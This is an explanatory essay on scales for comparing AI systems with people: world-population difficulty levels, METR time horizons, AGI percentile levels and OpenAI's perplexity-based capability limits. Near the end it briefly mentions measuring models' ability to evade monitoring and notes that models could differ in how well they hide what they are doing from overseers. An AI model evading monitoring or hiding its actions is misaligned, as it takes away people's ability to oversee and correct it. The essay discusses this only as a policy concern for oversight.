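Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose scales on which each level stands for a share of everyone alive. At level L, one person in B^L succeeds, where B is a number called the base. With a base of 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in 100 a level 2 task, and one in 1,000 a level 3 task. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is:

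L = −log(p) / log(B)

The scales come from ADeLe, an earlier system for rating what a question demands. A language model reads the question and uses written guidelines to rate it from 0 to 5 or higher on each of 18 dimensions, such as knowledge, attention and quantitative reasoning. The model doesn't see how any AI system answered. A question about an obscure treaty might rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning.

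Under ADeLe's rule of thumb, each step up in level makes success ten times rarer on every dimension. Romero and colleagues checked this against human results from five sources, including TIMSS, an international school assessment, and ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests. For each dimension, they took the questions where that dimension had the highest demand and fitted a line relating the rarity of success to the level. The slope gives the base, which is how many times rarer success becomes with each step up.

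| Scale | Base | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's rule of thumb | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 1 in 133 |
| Attention | 17 | about 1 in 4,900 |
| Volume (how much material there is to work through) | 32 | about 1 in 33,000 |

A model at level 3 in both knowledge and attention would be much more exceptional in attention, where only one person in 133 reaches even level 1.7. Romero and colleagues put the dimensions on a common scale and found that current AI systems compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

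The method failed for some dimensions. The base for comprehension and for spatial reasoning was about 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so level 5 tasks would be no harder for people than level 1 tasks. The researchers suggest moving some existing questions to lower levels and writing harder ones for the top. On questions about understanding other people, success rates rose at higher levels, probably because there were too few hard examples.

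The paper also uses two versions of the formula. The older one replaces p with p/√B, which raises every level by half a step. With a base of 10, level 3 then means one person in 316 instead of one in 1,000. This doesn't affect the bases, because it moves the whole line without changing its slope, but on the steeper scales it changes the number of people at each level by a factor of three or more.

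### From test takers to eight billion people

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. Each prompt gave the question, described the people who took the test, stated their success rate, and asked for the rate in a different population. The model had to allow for differences such as age, access to schooling, and how much people forget after they leave school.

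The researchers tested the method where they already knew the answer. They gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate how everyone who took the test had done. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points if they had assumed that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates correlated with the true success rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own rates correlated at about 0.83. The researchers would therefore have ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately by using the subgroups' rates without the language models.

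Errors of this size matter more for rare abilities. Suppose 20% of people can answer a question, which puts it at level 0.70 with a base of 10. An estimate 14 percentage points too low would put it at level 1.22, and one 14 points too high would put it at 0.47. If only one person in 1,000 can answer, overestimating the share by a single percentage point lowers the level from 3 to just under 2.

The real task is also harder than this test, in which the subgroup was part of the population whose results the model had to estimate. Going from pupils in a school assessment to all living adults, including those who never went to school, is a much larger step, and no data exist to check it. Romero and colleagues report that errors grew with cultural distance and warn that language models have Western biases. Many of the questions are multiple choice. People who guess among four options are right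 a quarter of the time, so results on such questions can't directly show what only one person in 1,000 can do.

Even an accurate world-population level would be the wrong comparison for some purposes. Most people have never studied cardiology, so a question that nearly every cardiologist can answer might be at level 3 or higher. A hospital would learn more from a comparison with cardiologists. World-population scales are better for showing where a model is strong or weak relative to people in general.

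### The time a person would need

METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. This is the item-response curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon is easier to interpret than a rating, and it doesn't change when stronger people enter a contest.

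It also doesn't mean that the model works for h hours. A model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reports on METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
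| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Forecasts based on the older trend were therefore too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the seven-month trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly 40 hours by November.

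A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that ability grows at a constant rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the doublings between GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon fall within that range, so the 17-fold difference probably overstates how much models improved in the two years between them.

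### Long tasks and human timings

METR measured how long a task takes by having people attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, this average left out people who gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time after eight hours. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth runs out of time, the task counts as two hours long. Including the fourth person at eight hours, the least they could have needed, would raise that to 2.8 hours.

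ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12 hours.

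The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because doubling every human time also doubles every horizon and leaves the growth rate the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error in the human times depended on task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and that the public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

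The longest tasks often have no measured human times. In January 2026, METR's collection had 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five. The other 26 times were estimates. The strongest models also succeeded on most of the tasks, which left few failures to show where their limit was. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

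Changing the tasks can also change the result. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

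A horizon of a work week therefore applies to tasks like most of METR's, with a clear goal and an automatic check. OpenAI estimated that in October its own coding agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a different index. But OpenAI's 46% estimate alone suggests a roughly tenfold gap between METR's tasks and a company's daily research.

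Some kinds of work have no time horizon. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it exists only if success falls as tasks get longer. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, uses percentiles of human performance to define levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The lowest AI level, "Emerging", means performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th, and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The paper rates narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones. It classes the chess engine Stockfish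 as a superhuman narrow system and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging general systems.

The comparison group includes only people with the relevant skill, such as adults who can read and write English for a test of English writing. This avoids ranking a medical model against people who never studied medicine, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. OpenAI's o1-ioi was at the 98th percentile of Codeforces users, just below Virtuoso, but at the 49th percentile, just below Competent, if the group includes only people as good as IOI contestants.

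The general levels also need a rule for combining tasks. A general system has to reach its level's percentile on most cognitive tasks, but the paper doesn't give a fixed list. A long list would make even the Competent level extremely demanding. If ten skills were unrelated, and a person had a 50% chance of beating the median practitioner in each, only about one person in 1,000 would beat the median in all ten. Most people have never practised most skills, so the true share is probably much lower.

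*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 less than 60%. A fixed list makes scores easier to reproduce than an open-ended one, but the equal weights are a convention. A model that can't store anything new in long-term memory loses only 10% of the total, though it might be of little use in many jobs.

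### Beyond the best human

All of these scales become less informative as AI systems overtake people. "Superhuman" is the top level in the Levels of AGI, so a system that barely beats the best person gets the same label as one that wins every time. Similarly, a system that finishes first in a contest gets no finite rating, because no person placed above it.

On the world-population scales, a question that only one person in eight billion can answer is at level 9.9 if the base is 10. With the bases estimated above, the highest human level would be about 14 in knowledge and 8 in attention. A question that nobody can answer has p = 0 and therefore no finite level. Researchers could still write guidelines for a level 15 question, since ADeLe's levels describe what a task demands, but no human results could show that they had set the level correctly.

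Time horizons can extend further, because even a five-year task can be measured by how long it takes a person. But nobody will pay people to spend five years on a test task, and some tasks have no human completion time because no person has done them. For example, OpenAI's system proved a result about Yang–Mills theory that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so any estimate of how long a person would need is a guess.

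Tests also can't measure further progress once a model has a perfect score, as two already do on Vals AI's IOI leaderboard. Harder questions solve this only if someone can check the answers.

Evaluators could instead connect systems to people through a chain of comparisons. If one system scores 91% against the best human, and a second scores 91% against the first, the second is rated 800 Elo points above the human. This method can fail, because one program beat the Go system KataGo but could itself be beaten by amateurs.

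Evaluators could also give people an advantage and measure how much of one they need to match an AI system. Psyho's guess that people would need several more days to match OpenAI's system at AtCoder is a rough estimate of this kind. The result is easy to understand, and evaluators could also vary the size of the human team. The method stops working when people can't match the system even with as much time as evaluators can afford to pay for.

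### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI relative to people

Measurement above the human range became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, used *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

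They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Perplexity is low when the tokens that actually come next had high probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log(pᵢ)

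Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th actual token, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time.

Pachocki argues that training a model to predict text produces most of its intelligence, and that later techniques mainly make use of it. The measure is also practical because it doesn't require human test takers, has no pass mark, and still shows small improvements long after a model has passed every exam.

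OpenAI published results for 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major mathematical results. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

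### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the same kind of curve for his company's models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it for a limit, which oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists. First, perplexity misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Second, developers can change a model's perplexity by adjusting the training or the test format. Third, a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

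The first drawback is easy to see in the figures for OpenAI's models. The table combines log-perplexities and general capability index scores from oaoage with OpenAI's published Codeforces ratings.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 808 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 1,673 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 2,724 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | – |

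GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity, but their ratings are more than 1,900 points apart. The o3 rating is from an early version and includes the effect of choosing among many answers, but that can't account for most of the gap. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores well below it on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same perplexity, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

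OpenAI's proposal to measure intelligence by perplexity fits the years 2023 to 2025 worst. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. In 2026, perplexity and capability improved together.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress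 less, because companies that could no longer improve perplexity would put more effort into everything else.

Companies also can't yet compare their numbers, because each measured perplexity on its own code and models divide text into tokens differently. Only the trends are comparable. A shared set of secret texts and a measure per character instead of per token would fix much of this. According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

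### Whether perplexity is human-relative

Perplexity is not a human-relative score. People wrote the text, but the score doesn't compare the model with them, so the model's result on that text would be the same if every person's abilities doubled. Perplexity is closer to a fixed standard, such as a runner's time over 100 metres.

Researchers could have people predict text too, but human performance would be a poor limit for the scale. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By that comparison, AI passed the human level before ChatGPT existed, when it was still far behind people at most work.

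Constantin reports that, under OpenAI's proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a comparison with human ability, but perplexity doesn't measure how easily people can monitor a model. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hide what they are doing.

Another way to give perplexity a human meaning would be to record which human-relative results appear at each value. Pachocki does something similar when he links 0.76 to new mathematics. But the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Such a table also seems unlikely to be reliable, since GPT-4o and o3 both have a value of about 0.90, yet GPT-4o is a weak contestant on Codeforces and o3 is among the best few hundred. A regulator that set a limit on perplexity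 would still have to test the finished systems to find out how far they exceeded people.
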